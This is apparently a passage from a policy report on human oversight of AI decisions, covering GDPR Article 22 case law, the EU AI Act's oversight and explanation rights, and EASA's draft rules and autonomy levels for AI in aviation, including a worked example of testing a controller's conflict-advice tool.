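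The booking-data case also shows when a human check is most useful. The system's alerts are often wrong, the reviewer can consult other information, and a traveller can usually wait a few minutes. A high error rate makes it much easier for overrides to do more good than harm. A controller supervising an AI system that rarely fails has none of these advantages.

Accountability alone is a weaker reason for keeping a human check, because it can turn the overseer into a "moral crumple zone", blamed for failures they had little control over. The best defence is that a fallible overseer can still prevent harm that nobody else can. This justifies keeping an overseer who demonstrably catches some serious errors without unacceptable drawbacks, but it does not justify approving a system because an untested overseer is present, a practice Green criticises.

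### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, people still have the right to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

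The word "solely" gives organisations a reason to put a person at the end of an automated process. To prevent token involvement, guidelines that the EDPB endorsed in 2018 require meaningful oversight by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

The Court of Justice dealt with a related way around the rule in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency whose scores predict whether people will repay their debts. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and the bank made the decision. If the Court had agreed, the woman would have struggled to get an explanation from anyone, because SCHUFA would not have counted as the decision-maker and the bank did not know how the score worked.

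The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract with the person. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score almost always led to a refusal. Article 22 therefore covered the score even though the bank had the formal power to decide otherwise.

This test under Article 22 concerns how much the outcome depends on the machine, whether or not that dependence is sensible, while Article 14 of the AI Act addresses automation bias, where people rely on a system too much. A bank may be right to trust a very reliable score and still draw strongly on it. An agreement rate of 95%, like that of the Spanish police officers who used VioGén, could suggest dependence under the reasoning in SCHUFA but would not show that the officers were biased. The Court did not set a percentage,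 so organisations will have to argue about borderline cases.

### What explanation the affected person can demand

The GDPR also entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The Court explained what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* in February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet, using an automated assessment, had rated her as not creditworthy enough.

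The Court held that the agency had to explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it had actually applied to her data to reach that result. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough. The agency might satisfy the requirement by telling the customer to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result.

The AI roster system in EASA's survey shows how this could work for aviation staff. Suppose the system, with no human involvement, repeatedly assigns a pilot weekend flights, and this affects the pilot's life enough for Article 22 to apply. The airline could explain that the system predicted the pilot would accept late changes because the pilot had accepted eight of the last ten. It could add that the system would have assigned the flights to someone else if the pilot had accepted fewer than five. The pilot might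 reply that six of the eight were favours during a colleague's illness, which an overseer who looked only at the system's output would not know.

An affected person who receives an explanation can therefore catch errors that the overseer misses. The explanation comes too late to stop a collision, but it is useful for decisions about credit, work and access, which an organisation can reverse.

Companies often refuse to explain their systems because the details are trade secrets. In the Dun & Bradstreet case, the Court rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied people access to information when disclosure would reveal a trade secret. The company must give the disputed information to the data-protection authority or the court, which weighs the competing rights and decides how much the person may see. This protects genuine secrets but can be slow, so a pilot who wants next month's roster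 changed may receive the explanation too late to contest it.

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It covers most high-risk purposes in Annex III, including allocating work based on personal traits or behaviour. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it can apply even when a person made the final decision using the system's output. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide such a right, so it should overlap with Article 22 less than it appears to.

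Neither right helps an air traffic controller who wonders why a tool recommends a left turn, because the controller is using the system and is not the subject of its decision. Any requirement to show an explanation on the radar display has to come from the rules on the system's design.

### Aviation's separate route

The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems affect aviation through Article 108, which amends the EU's basic aviation regulation. The Commission must take those requirements into account when it makes certain rules on AI safety components for aircraft, air traffic management and drones. Aviation thereby keeps its existing certification system, and EASA prepares the technical rules.

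These requirements are in Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act, which includes Article 14 on oversight and Article 13 on information for deployers. The deployer's duties in Article 26 and the right to an explanation in Article 86 are outside that section and are not brought into aviation law this way. EASA can still create duties for airlines and air traffic services under aviation law. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the terms of reference for this work, lists the regulations on air operations, aircrew and the licensing of air traffic controllers among those it intends to amend. If the amendments cover staffing and training as well as design, aviation could avoid the imbalance that Laux and Ruschemeier criticise.

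An airline may have to follow both sets of rules. EASA's framework would cover its cockpit assistant, while an AI system that assigns crew by predicting their behaviour would be a high-risk employment system under the AI Act's ordinary rules.

The Omnibus also narrows what counts as a safety component. Under the Council of the European Union's text, a system qualifies only if its provider intends it to prevent or mitigate risks to people or property. Systems intended solely for user assistance, efficiency or convenience do not qualify. A tool that warns controllers of conflicts clearly has a safety purpose. A tool that orders arrivals to save fuel might not, although a controller who followed its bad advice could still create a conflict. Whether a tool counts as a safety component will therefore depend heavily on how its provider describes it.

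### EASA's levels of AI

EASA classifies AI by how much it leaves to the human, and describes four levels in a paper for a meeting of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities (EASA, 2026). Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* explains how EASA divides the upper three. The examples in the table are approximate because a system's classification depends on its exact design.

| Level | What the AI does | Example |
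|---|---|---|
| 0 | Processes information without direct interaction with the user or a link to decisions | Background analysis of recorded flight data |
| 1 | Supports a person's understanding (1A) or decisions (1B) | MAHALO's advice on headings |
| 2 | Decides or acts under human oversight, in cooperation (2A) or collaboration (2B) with people | DIRC controlling some of a sector's aircraft |
| 3 | Acts with little or no real-time human intervention; people can override it at 3A but not at 3B | ARGOS controlling light traffic without supervision |

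The levels describe how much authority a system has, which does not always match its influence. A Level 1 tool only advises, but if a busy controller accepts everything it proposes, it has nearly as much effect on traffic as a Level 2 system. A regulator who demanded much less evidence for Level 1 would be assuming that controllers catch the tool's errors.

EASA's treatment of software tools raises the same problem. Its 2026 paper suggests that a tool may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. The tool does need qualification if people rely on its output in safety-related work without that verification. This is reasonable if verification means repeating the work by another method. It would be risky if an engineer's glance at a green rating counted as verification, because the exemption would then depend on how often engineers catch the tool's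 errors, which would be untested.

Pilots' organisations want a stricter limit on AI's authority. The European Cockpit Association told Halldale that humans must remain the only decision-makers and warned against rules that could give AI even limited operational authority. In African Pilot (2026), pilots' organisations argue that people can recognise when something looks wrong even though the data appear normal. They also warn about over-reliance, which weakens that ability. Their position would rule out much of Level 2, and the accident record does not establish that a human decision is always safer. But they have a strong case for situations that a system was not designed to handle.

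### What EASA's drafts ask for

EASA published its first set of proposed rules on AI, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. According to EASA, the proposal responds to the AI Act and creates a general framework that could later extend to other parts of aviation. It covers an AI system's whole life, from training data to performance in service. Organisations would have to define measurable performance indicators, detect deviations and keep traceable records.

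Halldale reports that the proposal does not allow a certified system to keep learning while in operation. Developers would have to retrain it offline and introduce the new version through a controlled process. A personal adviser like the one MAHALO set out to build could still learn a controller's habits from recorded traffic, but could not change its behaviour during a shift. This helps the overseer, whose knowledge of the system would otherwise go out of date without warning.

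The proposal builds on Issue 02 of EASA's Concept Paper, a March 2024 guidance document whose objectives EASA describes as not yet definitive guidance. Its human factors chapter covers explanations, human–AI teamwork and error management. One objective is for developers to define explanations that help users judge whether the system's decision or action is appropriate. This fits Westin and colleagues' view that designers should aim for understanding rather than agreement.

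The ethics objectives in the Concept Paper have short titles such as "Personal data privacy", "Competency gap" and "Risk of de-skilling". Waller's November 2025 presentation, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, links them to articles of the AI Act, including Article 14. The slides also show that EASA moved over-reliance from ethics to human factors. This change is sensible because human-factors specialists can test for over-reliance in a simulator, whereas an ethics review might only describe the risk.

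On 3 June 2026, EASA released Proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper. It adds guidance on reinforcement learning, the method behind MAHALO's optimised advice, and on symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules and knowledge. It also covers Level 3, including operations where the human user may be remote or absent (EASA, 2026). Article 14's model of an attentive overseer with a stop button is of limited use in such operations, so more of the safety has to come from the system and from people who monitor its performance over time.

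### An objective applied to a controller's aid

Suppose a company seeks approval for a Level 1B tool that detects conflicts and proposes a heading. The tool advises a controller to turn aircraft A ten degrees right so that A passes seven nautical miles behind aircraft B. The objective on explanations requires the company to decide what would help a controller judge this advice within a few seconds.

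The controller needs more than the passing distance, because the tool calculates it from assumptions that may be wrong. For example, the calculation may have B stopping its climb at 34,000 feet when the controller has just cleared B to 36,000. If the explanation shows the assumed level, the controller can compare it with the clearance at a glance, which even an accurate diagram of the neural network's internal activity would not allow.

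The company should then test whether the explanation helps controllers catch bad advice. Suppose they catch 50% of it without the explanation, and the company hopes to raise this to 70%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that improvement at the usual level of statistical significance, it would need about 90 pieces of wrong advice with the explanation and another 90 without it, if the responses were independent. If the tool gave wrong advice once in 200 times, live traffic would produce 90 errors only after about 18,000 pieces of advice, so the company would have to plant errors in a simulator. It should also include correct advice, to measure how often controllers wrongly override it.

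EASA suggests that authorities also ask, "Is the expected human role realistic in normal and abnormal operations?" If the tool gives 40 pieces of advice an hour and a proper check takes 30 seconds, checking them all takes 20 minutes of every hour. A company that promises full verification has to show that controllers have those 20 minutes, even in bad weather. If they don't, the company should tell the air traffic service which advice controllers can safely accept with a quicker check.

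To meet the competency and de-skilling objectives, controllers would need to see the wrong-level error in a simulator and practise regularly without the tool, with enough traffic to make the practice realistic.

The privacy objective concerns the record of each controller's responses, which an employer could misuse for discipline. The European Cockpit Association wants to ban punitive and commercial use of pilots' data and to require pilots' collective consent. Individual consent is a weak basis under the GDPR when an employer asks for it, because staff may not feel free to refuse. A collective agreement could set firmer limits, for example by giving the service only group results and leaving individual records with a training department that has no role in discipline.

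### Where the rules stand

None of the EASA proposals was final by September 2026. The consultation on NPA 2025-07 lasted three months, and EASA planned a second proposal for 2026, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025). The second proposal is meant to connect the general framework with existing rules for particular parts of aviation. EASA's September paper lists only the first proposal and mentions no final decision on it. Comments on Proposed Issue 03 closed on 12 August 2026.

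Because of the delay, controllers and pilots still do not know what their employers will have to do, which is the question that matters most to them. The delay probably does little harm to safety in the short term. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA does not expect to approve Level 2 or 3A systems before 2035. Level 1 tools will arrive sooner, and they depend heavily on whether people check their advice.

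The US Federal Aviation Administration has no equivalent of the AI Act to implement. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) proposes to work within existing aviation requirements, start with lower-risk uses and rely on industry standards where possible. It distinguishes AI that stays fixed after training from AI that continues to learn in use, much as EASA does. The agencies differ more in how they describe people's relationship with AI. EASA writes of "human–AI teaming", while the FAA warns against treating AI as a person and wants responsibility to stay with the people who design and use it. *Interpersonal trust, institutional trust and trust in technology in Air Traffic Control* (2026) lists in its references separate FAA human-factors guidance from 2025 for AI in the agency's own systems. The FAA's language makes it harder to blame the AI, but does not by itself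 give pilots or controllers the time and information they need to correct it.
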